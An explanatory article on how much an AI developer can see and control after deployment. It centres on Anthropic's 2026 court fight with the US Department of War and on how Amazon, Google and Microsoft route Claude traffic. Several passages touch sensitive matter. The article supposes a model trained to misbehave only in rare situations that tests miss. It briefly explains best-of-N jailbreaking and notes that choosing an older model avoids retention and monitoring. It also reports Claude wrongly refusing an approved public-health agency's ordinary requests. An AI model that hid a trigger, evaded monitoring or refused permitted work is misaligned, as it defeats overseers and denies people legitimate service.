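# Using an AI model without its developer's cooperation, and how such use is detected

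## What does a developer still control after deployment?

A company that trains a large AI model normally decides who may use it and on what terms. But a government or firm that the company has turned away may still gain access through a cloud provider, a contractor, an account in someone else's name, a legal order or a copy of the model. A customer in good standing may also use the model for work that its contract forbids. How easily any of this succeeds, and whether the developer finds out, depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

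The best documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that one federal court has since sided with the company, while another has upheld the designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The litigation also put on record what a developer can and cannot do to a model after handing it over.

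### Weights, servers and requests

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the numbers. The developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and nudges the weights again and again so that the model's predictions improve, and when training ends the weights stay where they are. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto a server with suitable chips and feeds in some text. The server then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one):

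p(next token) = f(text so far; W)

Here W stands for the weights. The server picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This loop doesn't change W or require a connection to the company that trained the model. An offline machine with the right chips will run the model as well as one in the developer's data centre.

The weights are also just a file, and not an impossibly large one. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes apiece, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. (That size is only an illustration; real models vary a great deal.)

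Most users have hosted access, which means they never handle the model file. They send a request over a network to a server that someone else runs, and the server returns an answer. The request contains the user's question, any attached documents and any standing instructions, and the server ordinarily needs all of this in readable form to compute an answer. Whoever runs the server can therefore log each request and answer, along with the account and the time. The operator can also close an account, put a filter in front of the model, or replace the weights with a newer set without the user doing anything.

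Someone who holds the weights doesn't need an account that the developer could close, and any logs are on that person's own disks. But the holder has to find the chips and engineers to run the model, and doesn't get later versions of it.

Intermediaries fall between these two positions. They are the cloud providers, contractors and resellers that serve a model to customers on the developer's behalf. An intermediary may run the model on a closed network, such as a classified one, whose traffic and logs never reach the developer. Claude entered military use this way when, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Anthropic made it available in late 2024 on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, with a security level up to "secret".

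### Training, classifiers and contract terms

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: the model's training, real-time safeguards, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, also has some of these layers. Moving the weights to someone else's machine affects the layers differently.

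Developers use a range of techniques, collectively called alignment, to make a model follow human values and intentions more reliably. These techniques change the model's weights, so their effects remain when the weights are copied or moved. A model trained to refuse a certain kind of request will tend to refuse it whether it runs on a laptop or a thief's server. This protection is limited because the model has only the text it is given and usually cannot check who is asking or why. Anyone who can train the weights further can also change what the model will agree to do.

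This layer also doesn't suit every customer. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that standard Claude may decline to work with classified material, and that it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. Similarly, in 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was an approved customer doing its ordinary job, and no one at Anthropic had decided to turn it away. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

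Safeguard classifiers are separate programs that score requests and answers while the model is in use. On the commercial version of Claude, they can sometimes intervene when they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful. A copy of the weights does not include them, so whoever runs the server decides whether to use a classifier and where its findings go. On the closed network, Claude Gov has a reduced form of this safeguard. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

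The usage policy is a set of contract terms that restrict what a customer may do, and it binds the parties who agreed to it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The version that the department's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the commercial policy. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

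Such a clause still seems to have some value. A large organisation with lawyers and auditors may well keep to terms that nobody outside can police. The department also fought hard to remove these two, which would be odd if it thought they had no effect, though it may have been fighting over the principle. But a developer has to learn of a breach before it can act on it, and the contract alone does not provide that information.

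### Five arrangements

The same model can run under very different arrangements, and a developer's position changes with each.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off access | Who supplies new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, within its privacy terms | The developer | The developer, whenever it likes |
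| Commercial cloud | Typically the cloud provider, alongside the developer | The cloud provider; the developer only as far as contract and set-up allow | The cloud provider; the developer through its contract with the provider | The developer, through the provider |
| Closed government network | The government or its contractor and cloud host, alongside the developer | The government and those who run the network for it | The government and its hosts | The developer, but the government decides when to install them |
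| Open-weight release (anyone may download the weights) | Everyone who has downloaded them | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody but the person running it | The developer, if it chooses to publish again |
| Stolen copy | The thief, alongside the developer | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, short of another theft |

Only the closed-network row is supported by a court record. The other rows follow from who operates the server. The commercial cloud row is the least certain, because two contracts with the same provider can give the developer quite different rights.

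The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, on the closed network, Anthropic's role stops at providing the model to the department or its main contractor. The company cannot view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, but the people who run the systems can. When President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, announced that it had blocked access to Claude with immediate effect, which it could do without Anthropic's help.

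The closed network is more like the stolen copy than the developer's own service in terms of who reads the requests and who can cut off access. Unlike the stolen copy, it comes with a signed contract and a supplier willing to deliver the next model, but neither lets the developer shut off the model already in use.

### Refusing a customer, a use or a new version

"The developer refused" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. A developer may decline to supply a certain customer at all. It may supply the customer but rule out a certain use. Or it may leave an existing arrangement alone and decline to hand over the next version. (A model that turns down a single prompt, as at the public health agency, is doing something else again, since no one at the company has made a decision about that prompt.)

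The simplest control is refusing a customer. In its public statement of February 2026 on the dispute, Anthropic said that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A firm that has been cut off might try to return under another name or through a reseller, but even if it succeeded, it would have only hosted access. Its requests would still go to a server run by the developer or an intermediary, with whatever classifiers that server uses, and a forbidden use could still expose the firm. In the same statement, Anthropic claimed to have shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude, which it probably could not have done without seeing some of the traffic.

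The Department of War, by contrast, was a welcome customer, but Anthropic refused it two uses. A false name doesn't help such a customer, because its identity was never the obstacle. A closed network helps a great deal, because it keeps the developer from noticing or stopping a forbidden use. It doesn't help a customer the developer has refused outright, because someone must first deliver the weights, and Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* limits access to those who work in classified environments. The effects of training also remain, so moving a model to a closed network does not change which tasks it has learned to decline.

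A developer still controls who gets new versions of its model. Deployed models do not change or wear out on their own, and Anthropic cannot update Claude the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one entirely. A customer with a working copy can therefore keep using it indefinitely, but that copy gives the customer no part of the next model. The closest example is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 under an initiative for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic chose who received it and later extended access to partners in government. Having an earlier Claude did not help anyone get it. An agency shut out of such a release would need a new way to get the model, whether through another customer's access, a legal order or theft.

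A developer gains more by withholding new versions when old ones fall behind quickly, as they have recently. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's first models that could control a computer, released in late 2024, could barely operate a browser, and that by February 2026 the company was claiming human-level skill at filling in forms and navigating web applications. A user limited to the 2024 models would have missed that improvement, though it might not matter much to someone who only wants documents summarised.

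The customer also has a say in which version it runs. Before a new Claude model goes into operation on the department's systems, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests. So the developer can withhold a new version, but it cannot force one on a customer who prefers the old model.

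Courts have disagreed about how much control a developer keeps after deployment. Anthropic accepts that it can influence its models before deployment but says it cannot do so afterward. The Washington appeals court thought the earlier influence was enough to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The point about updates fits poorly with a system in which the department tests each replacement and decides when to install it. The point about training is stronger, since whoever sets the weights shapes everything the model later does.

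### Seeing and stopping

A developer's visibility is its ability to learn who uses its model and for what. This is different from its power to stop a use, but the two are easy to confuse because they reliably occur together on the developer's own service, where staff who can read a log can usually also close the account.

In other cases, a developer can have visibility into how its model is used without being able to interrupt that use. On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true. (Anthropic disputes that the question signalled disapproval of any operation.) If Palantir had answered in full, Anthropic would have had some visibility, through a conversation between the two companies, but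 still no means of interrupting anything. It could have complained, gone to court, or withheld its next model.

A developer can also have some control over a model without seeing how it is used. It can withhold a new version from a customer while knowing nothing about what the customer does with the old one. A classifier on a contractor's server could enforce the developer's rules by automatically blocking forbidden requests, without reporting to anyone. The monitor on Claude Gov, by contrast, records but does not block, and any visibility it provides goes to people other than Anthropic.

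Even a complete log would leave much unclear to the developer, because it shows requests and not the purposes that a usage policy covers. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that software can generate long lists of targets for a human to approve, which automates most of the targeting but falls outside a narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. Claude might do part of such work inside a larger system without anyone at Anthropic being able to say where analysis ends and targeting begins. A request to rank a few thousand people by how often they have been in contact with a certain address could come from an office choosing whom to strike or from a health department tracing an infection, and the wording might be identical.

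## What did the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute show?

Claude had been on the Department of War's networks for more than a year when the department and Anthropic began a dispute over two restrictions in a contract. The department defended its punishment of Anthropic with claims about what the company could do to a model already in military use, and Anthropic challenged those claims in court. Both sides therefore had to explain publicly how a model on a closed network works.

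### From supplier to "supply chain risk"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, through Palantir's platform and Amazon's cloud. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, again through partners. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both disputed restrictions were already in force. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic until March 2, 2026.

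The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform run by the department. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user had intended. He also thought that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law could still allow surveillance that the law had not anticipated.

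Michael later told the court that at a meeting on December 4, during these talks, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. He described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The proposal relied on the department to call, because Anthropic had no other way of knowing that an exception was needed.

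The raid in Venezuela, and the reports that special forces had used Claude in it, came in the middle of these negotiations. Michael would later cite an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about an operation as a sign of the company's hostility. (Judge Lin left the operation and the contractor unnamed, but the description fits the question to Palantir about the raid.)

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it out of government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply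 Claude. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company. He also announced that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Civilian agencies moved faster. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered that firewalls block Anthropic's tools, and by the end of the following week the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models.

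Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk to national security.

The United States went to war with Iran within days of the ban, and its forces used Claude in the strikes, according to press reports. These reports are not court findings, but they are plausible because the department still had the model and its own phase-out allowed continued use.

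The dispute showed that a government can make it very expensive for a developer to keep its terms, even when it cannot force the developer to change them. Most of the immediate damage to Anthropic came through customers other than the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

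### Two statutes and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | March 26: suspended the designation and the President's and Hegseth's orders | April 8: left the designation in force |
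| Final ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier pose a risk of malicious conduct? | Yes | No |
| Later steps | The government's appeal against the interim ruling had been waiting for the Washington decision | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

The interim rulings already had opposite outcomes. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the April 8 order, in which the three appeals judges traced Hegseth's decision to a refusal by Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, and declined to intervene. The designation under the 2018 Act has therefore stayed in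 force since March, even while the California court had suspended the other one.

### What Judge Lin found about Claude Gov

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, one working day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation because it felt that the department had crossed one of its red lines. To do that, Anthropic would first have to learn what the department was doing with Claude and then gain access to the running model. It can do neither, according to the facts accepted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

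Anthropic sees neither the department's prompts nor the monitor's risk scores, and the usage policy is only a contract. If an officer asked Claude for something the policy forbids, Anthropic would receive no signal.

Anthropic also cannot interfere with a model it has already delivered. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the same thing in April. A deployed model is static, so it would not "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, a risk Michael had also warned about. Anthropic could change how Claude behaves on the network only by delivering a new model for the department to test and approve.

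These facts come mostly from declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Both had an obvious interest in describing the company as powerless, because the government's case rested on its supposed power. The government's response makes their account credible. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he did not repeat this claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. In later filings, the department's lawyers said real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

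The department gave up an argument that would have helped it a great deal, and that it was well placed to prove if it were true. It could have called on the people who operate the systems. It had also arranged an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions, but its lawyers cited no finding from it. The lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the department's testing when it helped their case.

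Judge Lin's findings have limits. "Undisputed" means that the other side did not contest a fact. She relied on written statements and the department's silence, not on an engineer's inspection of the network. She also specified that Anthropic lacks *direct* visibility into how the department uses its model, so a contractor or an official could still tell Anthropic about that use. Her findings concern Claude on the department's systems, and they don't settle what Anthropic can see when a civilian agency uses the ordinary commercial model, as the public health agency did.

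The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a model before delivering it. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss anything. This was enough to decide the case because the government had to produce evidence, but it is weaker as a technical argument. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in some rare situation that tests built around ordinary work might never produce. But the judge found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Tampering in advance would also be a poor way to enforce a usage policy, because Anthropic would have to guess what a forbidden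 use would look like and would never find out whether it had guessed right.

Without the technical case, only the department's statement that it couldn't trust Anthropic remained. Judge Lin ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which Congress limited to the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic had no legal basis.

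Anthropic won only part of its case. The judge rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and confirmed that the department may switch suppliers whenever it likes. The company kept its right to sell to the government on its own terms, but it gained no way to check whether the government follows them.

### How the appeals court reached the opposite result

The Washington court did not revive the claim the government had abandoned. The majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model, the possibility of updates and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports, occasions when the model had refused an agency's requests. So the two courts disagree much less about how Claude works than about what the law requires and how far judges should defer to the military.

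Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May 19 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both points are fair, but they apply to every large language model the department could buy. The third judge, Karen Henderson, focused more on motive. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as saying she saw no evidence of maliciousness, despite Michael's efforts to show it.

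Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and a good deal of it turned on the word "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last phrase takes its colour from the words before it and so requires bad intent. The majority disagreed. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, they took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the law is concerned with what a supplier does and not with why. (CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case and dislikes the decision, but it quotes the opinion at length.)

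The majority still needed some reason to think the risk was real. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence. The first is that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department feared that a refusal during an active operation could get people killed. This is the most substantial part of the government's case, because a refusal that comes from training will also happen on a closed network, without anyone at Anthropic knowing or doing anything.

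But there is little evidence for it. The refusals appear to be the ones at the public health agency, which was using the commercial model and not Claude Gov. They show that a model trained for the general public can be poorly suited to specialist government work. They are weak evidence of how a version that Anthropic adapted for national security customers, and the department tested before using, would behave.

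The other piece of evidence, according to Steptoe, was that Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate Claude's terms of use. This is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's account. She found that an executive had "questioned" a use, that the record didn't show whether the concern was technical, legal or moral, and that Anthropic took no step to stop it. Amodei then told the department, before the ban, that Anthropic had no objection. Michael himself described the use in a memo as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Perhaps the majority meant a different conversation, or perhaps Steptoe's one-sentence summary presents a question as an objection. Judge Lin's account is safer to rely on because she cites the documents.

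Henderson's dissent was entirely about the meaning of the 2018 Act. CCIA quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit intentionally subversive acts by deceptive means, and Steptoe reports that she would have required malicious intent and found the designation unlawful. She also argued that if motive is irrelevant, as under the majority's definition, a contractor is definitely a manipulator, not just a possible one, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits on its product that the department considers unreasonable.

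The technical findings bear on the word "able". Anthropic was willing to insist on its two restrictions, but it could not enforce them on a model it could neither monitor nor access. Henderson's description would fit a supplier whose software stopped working when a customer broke the terms much better than it fits Anthropic. The majority could reply that training gives the developer some control in advance, which is true for behaviour that training can instil. But neither of the disputed restrictions is easy to instil through training, because it is rarely clear from a single prompt whether it belongs to a mass surveillance programme.

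The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that Anthropic had won on in California. It accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected, but concluded that the department had acted because contract talks failed, not because of the company's public statements. It found that the urgency of the Iran war excused the lack of warning. The government kept using Claude Gov after the designation, but this did not sway the majority because it considered the continuing work limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls that argument "seemingly counterfactual".

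On October 13, Anthropic asked either the same panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic also challenged the majority for treating the missing notice as harmless. The government opposed the petition on November 18. It argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

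Such petitions usually fail. This one may have a better chance, because one judge dissented and a court in California had ruled the opposite way on closely related facts. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The full court had not decided whether to take the case when he wrote on November 20.

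### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems and networks within 180 days, or by September 1. The department missed that deadline, apparently by about four weeks. The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in the week before October 5, when the Pentagon said that use had ceased.

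The litigation may explain some of the delay, since the California injunction suspended Hegseth's order for months. But the injunction did not require the department to keep Claude, and the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force throughout. Practical difficulties probably contributed too. Contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to the government, and their trade associations told the court that members would have to re-engineer some of those products to keep their contracts.

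It is also hard to say what "ceased" covers. Some contractors sell the government products that send requests to Claude, while others used Claude to build products that no longer need it. Switching off Claude on a military network stops the first kind of product from using it there but doesn't affect the second. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors that they may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products for government work, even indirectly, so the department evidently can't assume that it already knows. Steptoe wrote in October that the department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, although it had told certain contractors to remove the products.

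During these seven months, the department kept using a model that its own government had banned, and Anthropic never told it to stop. For the first six months it was following a phase-out that the President and Hegseth had announced, and in September it was late by its own timetable. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if necessary, and he was still negotiating a new contract when the designation arrived. The seven months are therefore not an example of a government keeping a model against its developer's wishes.

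The case never tested what happens when a developer withdraws a model and the customer keeps using it. Judge Lin's findings suggest that the customer would be able to do so for as long as it was content with the version it had. Nobody had to decide whether Anthropic could then win in court or what a judge would order.

### Mythos

The government's use of Anthropic's later model, Mythos, can also seem to contradict the ban. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and Amodei discussed collaboration with White House officials on April 17. According to news reports from around that time, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it. The National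 Security Agency is part of the Department of War, and NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

Judge Lin rightly saw this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own products, but it is not evidence of unauthorised access. Anthropic offered Mythos to government partners and committed its own resources to the work, even while it was in court against another part of the government. No source suggests that either agency obtained the model without the company's permission.

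### Did the department break the two restrictions?

Nothing in the public record shows that the department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The reported uses in Venezuela and Iran don't establish either. The usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, among many other uses, and an operation can be lethal without using autonomous weapons. Anthropic said in February that it had never objected to any particular military operation.

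The lack of any accusation from Anthropic is hardly evidence that the department complied with the terms, though. Anthropic would have seen no prompts or risk scores whether the department never broke the terms or broke them every week, so it was about equally likely to stay silent in both cases. It would have learned of a violation only through a leak or an admission by someone on the government's side.

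Hegseth's stated reason for demanding "all lawful uses" was that no supplier should hold a veto over military decisions. He could believe that whether or not the department had plans for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the demand alone doesn't show that it had such plans, though it may have. The risk scores that the monitor on Claude Gov has been recording, and any logs the department and its contractors keep, would be better evidence. Judge Lin's findings don't reveal whether anyone in the department reads the scores.

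## What can a developer see when a cloud provider or contractor serves its model?

A developer can have just as little access to the logs on an ordinary commercial cloud. Many companies and agencies get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or buy a contractor's product that includes it, instead of buying it from Anthropic. What Anthropic learns about them depends on who runs the servers and what the contracts allow, and some of these arrangements changed during 2026.

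### One request, there and back

Suppose an official at a civilian agency uses a contractor's application to summarise case files. The contractor gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers. (The official is invented, but the set-up is a common one.)

The official signs in to the application, and the contractor or the agency's login system checks who she is. No one who handles the request later needs to check again. The application then assembles a prompt from her question, the files and the contractor's standing instructions. The contractor can log all of this under her name and can decline to forward the prompt.

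The application sends the prompt to Bedrock using the contractor's cloud credentials. AWS checks that the contractor's account may use the model, but it can't tell one official from another unless the contractor passes on more information. The contractor can turn on AWS's activity logging for its account, as AWS's *Data protection* recommends. AWS may run classifiers over the text. It can block certain requests, such as those with apparent child abuse images, and suspend the account.

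The prompt then reaches the model, which runs in what AWS calls a model deployment account. AWS keeps one of these accounts for each developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it. The developer cannot enter the account, so it sees no logs, prompts or answers. Claude may still decline the request because of its training. Otherwise the answer goes back through AWS and the contractor, which each have another chance to filter it. With most Claude models, Anthropic has learned nothing about the exchange by the time the official reads her summary.

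If the contractor had used Microsoft's service, Foundry, Anthropic would have received the prompt, because it operates the model there. It would have seen the contractor's account but not the official's identity, unless the prompt named her. It also might not have understood much of what it read. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports from conversations at Palantir that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a customised application. The rest is ordinary software, and the prompts may not show how it works.

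### Three clouds

For most Claude models, Amazon's cloud service and Google's (formerly Vertex AI, now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) do not pass conversations to Anthropic. In *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Sondre (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for one of its products. Anthropic's assurance there that it receives no conversation data covered those two clouds but not Foundry.

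Foundry works differently because Anthropic is the "data processor" there, the party that handles prompts and answers on the customer's behalf. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft described Claude in Foundry as a service that Anthropic hosted and managed. Customers can now choose to have it hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But Anthropic still operates the model, and automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust and safety staff, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). By contrast, Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure.

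Claude is available on AWS through two products. With Bedrock, AWS holds any text that must be kept, while with Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles it, as it does for customers who buy direct. A contractor that says its product "runs Claude on AWS" could mean either, so the name of the cloud isn't enough to tell which company has the text.

Some customers object to the developer seeing their traffic. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how and where data is processed. A developer that insists on seeing the traffic will lose some sales to less demanding competitors.

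Anthropic nevertheless asked for more data to be kept when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and answers from such models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that content can be kept for up to two years if Anthropic's classifiers flag it as breaking the company's rules.

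Anthropic's reason is that some misuse can't be seen in a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. The requests in an espionage campaign can each look like routine programming. A classifier that scores requests one at a time and doesn't retain them will have trouble detecting either kind of misuse.

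InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the new rule required Bedrock customers to accept a setting called "provider_data_share", under which AWS would send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for retention and human review. By November AWS had changed this. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the setting as a leftover, and AWS shares no content with developers even if a customer has chosen it. AWS keeps the Fable traffic for up to 30 days and does the human review that Anthropic requires. It is unclear whether any prompts reached Anthropic before the change.

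Google seems to have moved the other way. It keeps a list of "Advanced AI" models, including all versions of Mythos and Fable and several of OpenAI's, and stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. In August, Google Cloud named only itself as running the automated investigation of these logs, but by November it named the model providers as well. Customers of Fable 5 must also allow Google to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic tells customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic probably runs its detection tools on the logs that Google stores, which would make both statements true, but neither company says so explicitly.

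The table compares the three services for Claude. The details for Amazon and Google date from November 2026, and those for Microsoft from the spring and summer.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google (formerly Vertex AI) | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic receive prompts? | No | Not for most models; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 customers must allow sharing | Yes, because it operates the model |
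| Who runs abuse detection? | AWS | Google, joined by the developer for "Advanced AI" models | Anthropic |
| Can a customer avoid retention or review? | Yes for models before Fable; for Fable only with approval | The 30-day logging covers only "Advanced AI" models; exemptions from it need the developer's approval | Zero retention is available for earlier models; for Fable only to eligible organisations |
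| What else can Anthropic learn? | Which accounts seek an exemption for its models | Which projects seek an exemption | Customers' contact details and how much they use |

The bottom row matters because it is sometimes all that the developer gets. Anthropic could see from Microsoft's usage figures that a small contractor's traffic had risen twentyfold in a month. The figures wouldn't explain the rise, but Anthropic would know whom to contact. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also allowed AWS to compile classifier metrics and share them with developers, though not the text behind them. That line had been removed by November. When Claude 3 was current, Google forwarded customers' access requests to Anthropic for approval, according to an answer in *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

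### Who can opt out

A customer that refuses all data retention ordinarily can't use Fable on Bedrock, because AWS rejects its requests with an error message. But it can still use Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS stores nothing. Someone who wants to hide their use therefore has a reason to choose a slightly older model, if it is good enough for the job.

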